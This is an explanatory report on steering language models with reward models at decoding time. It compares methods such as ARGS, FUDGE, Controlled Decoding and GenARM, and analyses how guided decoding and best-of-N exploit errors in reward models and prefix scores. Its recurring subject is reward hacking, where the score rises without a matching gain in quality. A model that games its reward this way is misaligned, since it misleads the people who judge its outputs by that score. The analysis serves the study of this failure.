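# Token-level reward-guided decoding and its susceptibility to reward exploitation

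## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward model while it writes?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes without retraining it. The language model, called the *base model* below, produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A second model, the reward model, gives a text a score that is meant to reflect how good people would find it. Reward-guided decoding uses such scores to raise some of the next-piece probabilities and lower others as the base model writes.

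Reward-guided decoding is appealing because an operator can use the same base model with different rewards and adjust the strength of the guidance for each request. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how developers use reward signals, classifies this approach as an inference-time method, as opposed to reinforcement learning, which uses the reward to update the weights. Guidance requires scoring unfinished answers, but reward models usually learn from finished ones.

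### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. The base model takes the prompt and the tokens written so far, together called the *prefix*, and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end.

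*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists the common decoding rules. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws at random after sharpening or flattening the probabilities, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Beam search extends several candidate prefixes at once. All of these rules use only the base model's probabilities.

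The probability of a whole text $y$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token with probability 0.6 has a log probability of −0.51, and one with probability 0.1 has −2.30. Guidance adds a term to these log probabilities. Adding $c$ to a token's log probability multiplies its probability by $e^c$, and the decoder then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one.

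### Where the reward comes from

To train a reward model, developers show annotators a prompt with two finished answers and ask which is better. The reward model $r(x,y)$ is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

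$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the reward for the annotator's chosen answer is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's.

The loss depends only on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt does not change it. More important for guided decoding, both answers in every pair are complete. The trained network will still output a number for half a sentence, as it will for any string, but nothing in the loss determines what that number should be.

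The labels are noisy too. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known human-feedback projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Even a reward model that fitted such data perfectly would still be a proxy for what people want.

### The distribution that guidance aims for

Simply maximizing the reward is a bad goal. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum would then be a model that writes the single highest-scoring text every time, and this would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. One looks for the distribution $\pi$ over whole texts that maximizes

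$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x))$ over texts drawn from $\pi$. Its unit here is the nat, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The number $w$ is the *reward weight*; most papers write $\beta$ for $1/w$. The solution has a closed form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}$$

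*EXACT* (2026) derives the optimal distribution $p^*$ with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative for each text to zero gives $\log(\pi/p) = w\,r$ plus a constant, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant. Throughout its analysis, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses an identity that gives the result more quickly: any distribution $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by exactly $\frac{1}{w}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$. This quantity is never negative, so no distribution does better than $p^*$.

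The target is the base model's distribution, reweighted by reward. If one finished text has a reward 1 higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^w$, which is about 2.7 at $w = 1$ and about 20 at $w = 3$. At $w = 0$, the target is the same as the base model's distribution. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels against $Z(x)$, so it doesn't matter that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary.

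Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same target. Korbak and colleagues describe the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. In their account, fine-tuning changes the weights to approximate the resulting posterior, while decoding-time methods try to sample from it without changing the weights.

Drawing those samples is hard because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than $10^{165}$ texts of length 32. One exact method avoids the sum by drawing a complete text from the base model, keeping it with probability proportional to $e^{w\,r}$, and otherwise discarding it and starting again. This can take many attempts. When Rohatgi and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", 6 of its 10,000 attempts, each 32 tokens long, passed. They also prove that for any procedure restricted to base-model samples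 and rewards for finished texts, the number of reward evaluations must in general grow in proportion to the largest ratio $p^*(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$. That ratio can reach $2^{32}$ for a text of 32 tokens even when the target never more than doubles the probability of any single next token.

### From whole texts to the next token

That last fact suggests a way out, which is to make the correction in small steps. Take a prefix $s$ and add up the target probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. The sum comes to the base model's probability of the prefix, times $V(s)/Z(x)$, where

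$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations of } s \text{ by the base model}}\big[e^{w\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

Now do the same for the prefix extended by one token $v$, and divide the second result by the first:

$$p^*(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}$$

Because the denominator is the same for every candidate token, the exact next-token probability under the target is proportional to the base probability times the average of $e^{w\,r}$ over the base model's continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues credit this identity to earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Yang and Klein, and newer papers such as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derive it again. The average is over what the *base* model would write next, even though the guided decoder will write the rest.

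A toy case from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how many drafts the identity can save. A base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable only if it contains no c, so a factor of 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others replaces $e^{w\,r}$. For 32-letter texts, only about one in 431,000 of the base model's complete drafts is acceptable. With the exact $V$, the decoder never writes c and chooses a or b with equal probability at each step, so its first draft is already a correct sample.

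This identity still leaves an intractable sum, because $V$ for the bare prompt is $Z(x)$. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) meets the same obstacle with a reward that splits into one contribution per token. The paper shows that exact sampling requires reweighting each token by both its own contribution and a "future correction", a factor that accounts for everything still to come. Leaving out this correction is exact only at the last token.

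Practical methods therefore replace $V$ with something feasible to compute. A *prefix score* is any number that a method assigns to a prefix to choose the next token. A *value function* is a prefix score defined by the rewards of the finished texts that the prefix can lead to. The exact prefix score is $\frac{1}{w}\log V(s)$, which equals the reward for a finished text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a different value function. They train a scorer to predict the plain average of the reward, without the exponential. It solves a token-by-token objective that they call more restrictive than the whole-text one.

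Whatever the score is, each reweighting step multiplies every prefix score by $w$, adds the result to the base model's log probability, and rescales. Suppose three tokens are possible.

| Token | Base probability | Prefix score | Guided, w = 1 | Guided, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

At $w = 1$ the unscaled weights are 0.6, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$, and dividing by their total of 2.15 gives the fourth column. The three tokens are now roughly equally likely, and the base model's probabilities still affect the result. At $w = 3$ they have little effect, and a token that the base model would have written one time in ten comes up six times in seven. The KL divergence of this step is 0.30 nats at $w = 1$ and 1.69 nats at $w = 3$, and the per-step divergences add up over a whole text.

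### Choosing among finished texts instead

The standard point of comparison is *best-of-N*. The base model writes N complete answers independently, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This method needs no prefix scores, and the base model writes every answer from start to finish without interference. Its drawbacks are computation and delay, since the user sees nothing until all N drafts are complete. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, a bound that Mudgal and colleagues use to put it on the same axis as guided decoding. For N = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats for the entire text, barely more than the single step at $w = 3$ in the table. A larger N selects more strongly for reward, which leaves more room for exploitation.

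### Two errors to exploit

*Reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking or over-optimization, means raising the score without improving the quality that the score was supposed to track. In guided decoding, the optimization pressure comes from the decoding rule, which shifts probability toward whatever scores high at every step. The base model is frozen and has not learned to maximize reward, and nothing alters the reward model. The decoding rule exploits the reward model only in the sense that it reaches texts that the reward model scores too highly.

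A reward score can be too high for either of two reasons. This report separates them to frame the question about guided decoding, but the distinction is not a published result.

*Reward-model error* is the gap between the whole-output reward and the quality we actually want. Any method that uses the reward model can exploit this error. For example, if annotators tended to prefer longer answers and the reward model learned that preference, best-of-16 will tend to return the longer drafts. A token-level decoder with a perfect $V$ will also shift toward longer outputs, as will a model fine-tuned on the same reward.

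*Prefix-score error* is the gap between a prefix score and what the whole-output reward implies for the prefix's continuations. Best-of-N cannot exploit this error because it never scores a prefix. If the score of 2 for token C in the three-token example were a mistake and the right score were 0, C's probability should be 0.07 at $w = 1$ and 0.015 at $w = 3$. The mistake raises these to 0.34 and 0.86. An error of $\varepsilon$ in one token's score multiplies that token's odds by $e^{w\varepsilon}$, so a larger reward weight amplifies errors just as it amplifies correct differences between scores.

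Rohatgi and colleagues provide a real case with stories written without the letter "e". Besides drawing complete drafts, they ran a common shortcut that bars any token containing an "e" at each step. This amounts to giving every prefix without an "e" the same score, however hard it will be to continue. In one of the resulting stories, somebody "wants to buy two hamburgars". The prefix score is a more likely cause of this misspelling than the reward, because it did not penalize "two hamburg" even though the usual next letter was the forbidden one. The reward checks for the letter and ignores spelling, but the exact target uses the same check and still makes misspellings improbable. It gives each story without an "e" a probability proportional to its probability under the base model, which is low for misspelled stories.

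Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between specifying the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. Their second category is broader than prefix-score error because it also includes, for example, a fine-tuned model that never reached its optimum.

Scoring the finished text helps to tell the two errors apart. If the prefix scores were high but the whole output gets a low reward, the prefix scores were probably wrong. A high reward for a whole output that people dislike suggests an error in the reward model. This second diagnosis is less certain, because a bad prefix score can push the decoder into odd texts unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors may well be larger. The reward model then scores the text wrongly, but the decoder would not have produced that text without the bad prefix scores.

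## How do the main methods choose the next token?

Most token-level methods run the same loop. The decoder shortlists the k tokens that the base model finds most probable, a scorer gives each candidate a prefix score, and the decoder chooses by the sum

$$\log p(v \mid s) + w\cdot \mathrm{score}(sv)$$

where $sv$ is the prefix $s$ with the candidate token $v$ added. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. The source of the score determines what data the scorer needs, how often it has to run, and what kind of prefix-score error the decoder can exploit.

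Papers count scorer calls in different ways. Below, one call means running the scorer on one text, so scoring ten candidates in a single batch counts as ten calls. Some scorers output a number for every token in the vocabulary in one pass over the prefix, which counts as one call.

### Running an ordinary reward model on unfinished text

The simplest option is to ignore the fact that the text is unfinished. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take a reward model that has learned from pairs of complete answers and run it on the prefix plus each candidate token. The name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, and the adjusted score is

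$$\log p(v \mid s) + w\, r(sv)$$

The paper uses the base model's logit for each candidate token instead of its log probability. The two differ by the same constant for every candidate, so this doesn't change which token is chosen.

ARGS has two variants. In the previous section's three-token example, the sums for tokens A, B and C at w = 1 are −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30. ARGS-greedy always picks B because it has the largest sum. ARGS-stochastic divides each sum by a temperature τ and samples in proportion to the exponential of the result. At τ = 0.7, the paper's setting, it picks A about 26% of the time, B 40% and C 35%. Dividing by τ also scales the reward, so the effective reward weight is w/τ, which at this setting raises a nominal weight of 1.5 to 2.1.

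With a shortlist of two tokens (k = 2), the decoder would never pick C, the least probable of the three, however high C's reward. This crudely limits exploitation at each step, because the decoder can only pick tokens that the base model ranks near the top, but it doesn't limit how far a long series of such picks can drift.

Khanov and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples in which crowd workers marked one of two responses as more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses to make the base model, then trained the reward model from that base model with a pairwise loss. The reward model picked the annotators' choice in 74.58% of validation pairs.

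With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS-greedy raised the average reward by 19.56% over plain greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results, so the gain shows that the search works but is little evidence of quality. In a more independent check, GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the comparisons with greedy decoding. The sampled variant of ARGS had a slightly lower reward than ARGS-greedy (6.56 against 6.87), but its output was less repetitive.

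ARGS calls the reward model k times per token, once for each candidate. Each call only has to process the new token, because the reward model can reuse its computations for the prefix. With OPT-2.7b as the base model and k = 10, generating a response took 1.9 times as long as with greedy decoding. Raising k from 10 to 40 made little difference to the results.

### Learning to predict how a text will turn out

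Instead of running a whole-output reward model on half a text, one can train a scorer to predict the outcome of the finished text from the half. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set the pattern for this. The name is short for Future Discriminators for Generation. They wanted text with a yes-or-no attribute $a$, such as formality, and started from Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid s, a) \propto p(v \mid s)\, P(a \mid sv)$$

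The base model supplies the first factor. A classifier $B$ estimates the second, the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. The adjusted token score is $\log p(v \mid s) + \log B(sv)$, with no adjustable reward weight. Multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would strengthen the guidance, but Yang and Klein chose not to because it would depart from the Bayesian formula.

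When every text is either acceptable or not, this is the exact identity from the previous section, because the average over the base model's continuations is then the probability of ending up with an acceptable text. FUDGE would sample exactly from the target if $B$ were perfect for this base model and the decoder considered every token, but $B$ is an approximation and the decoder considers only the top 200 tokens.

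The training trick is to cut each labelled text at every position and give every resulting prefix the label of the whole. A text of n tokens yields n examples. The classifier then minimizes the usual log loss, with $a$ equal to 1 or 0:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a \log B(x_{1:i}) + (1-a)\log(1-B(x_{1:i}))\big]$$

An opening word like "The" appears in both formal and informal texts, so the classifier learns to give it a probability somewhere in the middle. Longer prefixes are more informative, so the predictions move closer to 0 or 1 as the text goes on.

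Yang and Klein tested such a score on poetry. Given the first line of a Shakespearean couplet, the system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained three predictors, one for each requirement, on prefixes from 10 million texts generated by GPT2-Medium. The rhyme predictor used a contrastive loss instead of the log loss. At decoding time they added the three log probabilities, which assumes that the requirements are independent given the text so far. GPT2-Medium on its own never succeeded in 154 attempts. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's lines passed the automatic checker 45% of the time, mostly because the checker was narrow.

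One of the successful lines ends "That's pretty clear", to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have come too early right after the seventh syllable, so the decoder wrote "pretty" first. A scorer that checked only whether the text rhymed so far would not have favored "pretty".

FUDGE's classifier takes the prefix with each candidate appended, so under the convention above, token-wise FUDGE makes 200 scorer calls per token, although Mudgal and colleagues count only one. Yang and Klein kept the computation manageable by using small classifiers.

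### A graded reward and a cached scorer

FUDGE handles attributes that a text either has or lacks. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, moved to graded labels and made the scoring much cheaper. Their method, RAD, shortlists the top k tokens and samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_v + w\,\rho(sv))$$

where $z_v$ is the base model's raw output for token $v$ and $\rho(sv)$ is the reward model's prediction, between 0 and 1. (The paper writes β for the reward weight itself, not for its inverse.) Because the score never leaves that range, one candidate can gain at most a factor of $e^w$ over another in a single step.

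The reward model is a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small. It is *unidirectional*, meaning that its internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the model can store them and compute only the new one. This reduces the number of tokens processed when scoring $k$ candidates at each of $m$ steps from the order of $km^2$ to the order of $km$. The method still makes $k$ reward model calls per generated token and has to hold the stored representations in memory.

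Training uses texts with a human label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1. For a text of length $l$, the loss compares the prediction $\rho_t$ after each token with that one label:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(\rho_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

The factor $t$ gives later prefixes more weight. In a ten-token text, the first prefix gets 1/55 of the total weight, the full text gets 10/55, and the last five prefixes together get nearly three-quarters. This is sensible because the first word of a comment is weak evidence of whether the comment is toxic. It also means that the scores the decoder uses first get the least weight in training.

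For the detoxification task, Deng and Raffel trained on 2 million comments with toxicity labels. The squared loss pushes each prediction toward the average label of comments that start with the same prefix. The score therefore reflects how people in the dataset continued that prefix, but the base model may continue it quite differently. A FUDGE classifier trained on the base model's generations avoids this mismatch.

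RAD nevertheless worked well on this task. An outside toxicity classifier, the Perspective API, scored 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of any method compared. The results for steering sentiment are harder to interpret. The classifier that scored them was trained on SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews that was also part of the reward model's training data, so the two may make the same mistakes.

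The added computation depends almost entirely on the size of the scorer relative to the model it guides. Deng and Raffel calculate that guiding GPT-2 Large with GPT-2 Small makes decoding take 3.4 times as much computation, while guiding LLaMA 65B with the same scorer adds only about 3%.

### Value functions for the base model

Controlled Decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, explicitly links its prefix score to the base model by using the plain-average value function from the previous section, written $V(s)$ below. The token-wise version therefore gives token $v$ an adjusted score of $\log p(v \mid s) + wV(sv)$. The paper offers two ways to train the scorer.

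The first, CD-FUDGE, borrows Yang and Klein's trick. It draws a complete response from the base model, scores it with the whole-output reward model, and trains the scorer to predict that reward from every prefix $s_t$ of the response:

$$L_F = \frac12\sum_t \big(V_\theta(s_t) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The reward for a single response can be far from the average, but the errors cancel out over many responses. If 30% of the continuations of a prefix earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each training example pulls the prediction toward 0 or 1, and the prediction with the smallest expected loss is 0.3. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the same as if the training target were the true value.

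CD-Q, their own proposal, replaces the noisy reward with an average of the scorer's current estimates one token later:

$$L_Q = \frac12\sum_t \big(V_\theta(s_t) - u_t\big)^2, \qquad u_t = \sum_v p(v \mid s_t)\,V_\theta(s_t v)$$

At the end of the text, the target $u_t$ is the actual reward. Training treats $u_t$ as a fixed number, so the loss moves the current estimate toward the later one, and information about the reward spreads backwards from the last token. The training texts no longer have to come from the base model, but computing each target requires the base model's next-token probabilities. CD-FUDGE's targets are noisy but right on average, while CD-Q's are smoother but carry over any mistakes in the scorer's own later estimates, a common trade-off in reinforcement learning.

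In an experiment that rewarded longer responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were much noisier than CD-Q's. On helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers were considerably less accurate than the original reward model. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often each gave the higher score to the complete response that people had preferred. The reward model did so on 70.9% of test pairs, CD-FUDGE on 62.9% and CD-Q on 63.1%. Guessing would get 50%, so both scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The correct value of a complete response is its reward, so a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model. Prefix-score error therefore remains even at the last token, where prediction should be easiest.

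At decoding time, the scorer outputs values for all possible next tokens at once, so token-wise Controlled Decoding needs one scorer call per token. The same scorer can be used in a *blockwise* mode, where the base model generates K candidate blocks of M tokens, the decoder keeps the block with the highest prefix score at its end, and the process repeats from there. This mode has no reward weight, and a larger K makes selection stronger.

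Blockwise decoding makes K calls for every M tokens. With K = 4 and M = 32, that is one call for every eight tokens, though the base model generates four times as much text as the user sees. The bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N applies to each block, so the total bound for a 128-token response is about 2.5 nats at these settings. In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, blockwise control improved substantially on the baselines, while token-wise control improved on them only slightly. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence.

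Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, arrived at much the same method independently. They also sample complete responses from the base model, score them with a reward model, and train a separate network to estimate the average reward from each prefix. Their training algorithm, TD(λ), mixes the two kinds of target that Controlled Decoding uses separately. Working backwards from the end of a response of length T, where the target $G_T$ and the value $V(s_T)$ both equal the reward, each earlier target is

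$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\,V_\theta(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}$$

At λ = 1, the target for every prefix is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. At λ = 0, the target is the current estimate for the next prefix. This resembles CD-Q, except that CD-Q averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one that came next.

Han and colleagues estimate the value of one extended prefix at a time, because they considered a network with a separate output for each of tens of thousands of tokens hard to train. Value Augmented Sampling therefore makes k calls per token where Controlled Decoding makes one. It also treats the tokens outside the shortlist differently from ARGS and RAD, which discard them:

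$$\text{adjusted score} = \begin{cases}\log p(v \mid s) + wV(sv) & v \text{ among the top } k\\ \log p(v \mid s) + w\bar V(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar V(s)$ is the average value of the k candidates. An unlikely token can still be selected, but its score neither favours nor penalizes it relative to the average candidate. The method needs the base model's output probabilities but not its weights, and Han and colleagues used it to adapt GPT-3.5 through an API.

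This formula generally doesn't solve the whole-text problem of maximizing reward at a limited KL divergence, although Han and colleagues present it as the solution. The exact solution averages $e^{wr}$ instead of $r$, which can give very different results. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 1, while token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Their plain averages are equal, so Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling give them the same score. The exact target multiplies B's odds against A by 1.5 at w = 1 and by 10 at w = 3, because a larger w puts more weight on the best outcomes. The plain average is the right score for a decoder that guides only the current token and leaves the rest to the base model. Using it may yield less reward, but that could be an advantage if the rare very high rewards are the reward model's mistakes.

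### Writing out the continuation instead of predicting it

A scorer that predicts the outcome of a text is a substitute for finishing the text and looking. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, go back to finishing it. Their method, Transfer Q*, trains no scorer. For each of k candidate tokens, a language model writes a completion τ, and the reward model scores the result:

$$\log p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid s) + w\, r(sv\tau)$$

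The completions come from a model already fine-tuned on human preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that Controlled Decoding gets the wrong value by averaging over the original base model's continuations, because a guided decoder will write the rest of the text better than the base model would. This objection applies only to the plain average. The exact formula also uses the base model's continuations, but it compensates by averaging the exponential.

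Their formula also takes its token probabilities from the aligned model, so the method steers a model that has already moved toward the reward. If that model learned from the same reward, the reward counts twice, once in the fine-tuning and again in the decoding. This is the *direct* version. The *indirect* version covers an aligned model that learned a different reward $r_{\text{BL}}$. It multiplies the reward of each completion by the ratio of its probability under a model aligned to the intended reward to its probability under the available one. No such intended model exists, but the ratio follows from the closed-form solution:

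$$\frac{p_r(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{BL}}(y \mid x)} \propto e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\text{BL}}(x,y))/\beta}$$

where β is the inverse reward weight of the fine-tuning. Completions that the intended reward favours more than the old one did count for more.

As written, Transfer Q* draws one completion per candidate token, so chance in that single draw affects the score. Completions take a lot of computation, and *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reports that the implementation stops each one after 20 tokens. With k = 10 candidates, choosing one token still requires generating about 200. The reward model therefore usually scores unfinished text, as it does in ARGS, but 20 tokens further along.

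Chakraborty and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s responses at least as good as Controlled Decoding's in 65% to 67% of comparisons. However, they didn't have Mudgal and colleagues' code and compared against an approximation that had no trained scorer. The result is weak evidence of how Transfer Q* would do against Controlled Decoding itself.

### A reward for every token

GenARM tackles the problem at the point where the reward model learns. Xu and colleagues give the reward model the form of a language model. It outputs a probability distribution $\pi_r$ over the next token, and the reward of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

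$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They call this an autoregressive reward model. It learns from the same pairs of finished answers as an ordinary reward model, with almost the same loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t \log\pi_r(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})\Big)$$

Here $\beta_r$ is a scaling constant. The human labels still apply to whole answers, so the network has to divide the credit among tokens by itself. In one example, after training on harmlessness data, it did so plausibly, giving high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

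At decoding time, GenARM gives each candidate token $v$ the adjusted score $\log p(v \mid s) + w\log\pi_r(v \mid s)$. One pass of the reward model over the prefix gives the reward of every possible next token, so GenARM needs one reward-model call per generated token and no shortlist of candidates.

Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can produce the same target distribution as any ordinary reward. Subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from an ordinary reward turns it into a log probability, and the target distribution stays the same because the subtracted quantity depends only on the prompt. The proof concerns the distribution over whole texts, but the token-by-token rule is a further approximation that omits the "future correction" Tan and colleagues identified for rewards of this kind.

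For example, suppose w = 1 and one token remains after the current choice between A and B. After A, the base model and the reward model both give probability 1 to the same final token. After B, both give probability 0.5 to each of two final tokens. Every text through B therefore loses another 0.69 in reward at the last step, and the exact target halves B's odds to account for this. GenARM's rule leaves out this correction, so it chooses B too often. This error would remain even if the reward for the whole text were flawless.

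The reward weights of these methods aren't comparable either, so we can't tell from w alone which method optimizes harder. GenARM's main experiment used w = 1, compared with 1.5 in ARGS. But Xu and colleagues trained with $\beta_r$ = 0.05, so the reward in GenARM's pairwise loss is one-twentieth of the summed log probabilities, and the decoding weight relative to that reward is 20. RAD's weight multiplies a number between 0 and 1, which is a third scale.

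The loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Unlike DPO's loss, GenARM's doesn't include the base model's probabilities, so one GenARM reward model can guide several base models. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from the same family.

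GenARM's developers also ran the most useful direct comparison of these methods, on 300 HH-RLHF prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. With ties counted as half a win, GenARM scored 69% against both ARGS and Transfer Q*, and 51% against DPO. ARGS and Transfer Q* scored only 27% and 34% against DPO. The developers were testing their own method, and they ran ARGS and Transfer Q* with default settings, but the gaps are large.

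With a base model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, writing 128 tokens on one GPU took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS and 130.53 with Transfer Q*. ARGS was only 6% slower than GenARM, even though it made ten reward-model calls per token instead of one, because batching and stored computations make extra calls on the *same* prefix fast. Transfer Q* took much longer because it writes new text for each candidate.

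### Which methods are still in use, and how they compare

Recent papers still use ARGS and GenARM as reference points. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS-greedy as its token-level baseline, with k = 25 and a reward weight of 0.5 or 1.0 depending on the benchmark. GenARM has become the starting point for work on balancing several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For this, GenARM trains one reward model per goal and adds up their weighted log probabilities. *PARM* (2025) keeps the reward formula but mixes parameters inside a single reward model to suit the user's preferences, and *UniARM* (2026) builds on both GenARM and PARM. Controlled Decoding also uses FUDGE's training scheme, as the CD-FUDGE loss.

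Whether a scorer can be reused with a new base model depends on what it estimates. A reward model that scores text isn't tied to a particular base model, but a value function is, because a different base model would continue the same prefix differently. In practice, a value function may still work with another base model. Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and it continued to perform well on two larger ones without retraining. FUDGE and GenARM also need the new base model to split text into the same tokens as the scorer.

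In the table, "added term" means what the method adds to the log probability of token $v$.

| Method | Added term | Training data for the scorer | Calls per token | Retrain for a new base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | $w\,r(sv)$ | Preference pairs of finished answers | k (10 by default) | No |
| FUDGE | $\log B(sv)$ | Every prefix of texts with a yes-or-no label | 200 | Not if the tokens match, but no longer exact in principle |
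| RAD | $w\,\rho(sv)$ | Every prefix of texts with a graded human label | k | No |
| Controlled Decoding, token-wise | $wV(sv)$ | Prefixes of responses, with whole-output rewards; CD-FUDGE needs base-model samples | 1 | In principle yes; CD-Q transferred without it |
| Controlled Decoding, blockwise | None; keeps the best of K blocks | Same as token-wise | K/M | Same as token-wise |
| Value Augmented Sampling | $wV(sv)$, or $w\bar V(s)$ outside the top k | Base-model samples with whole-output rewards | k | In principle yes |
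| Transfer Q* | $w\,r(sv\tau)$, added to the aligned model's log probability | None beyond the ordinary reward model | k, plus k completions | No scorer to retrain, but needs an aligned model |
| GenARM | $w\log\pi_r(v \mid s)$ | Preference pairs of finished answers | 1 | Not if the tokens match |

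## How is a reward model exploited when only finished outputs are scored?

Best-of-N is a useful baseline for token-level guidance because it never scores a prefix. A lot of exploitation still occurs, and all of it comes from errors in how reward models score whole outputs.

### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of ten rewards is then on average 2.18 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of rewards, so each accounts for half of that figure. On average, the chosen answer is 1.09 better than the mean, and its reward overstates its quality by 1.09. With 1,000 answers, both numbers rise to 2.29.

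Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For independent, normally distributed quality $q$ and error $z$, with reward $r = q + z$,

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated what the item is worth, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the term to best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

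Under this rule, more drafts always improve quality, but by less than the reward indicates. Quality falls as N grows only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers than among ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps, and a larger N makes the drafts more likely to include such answers.

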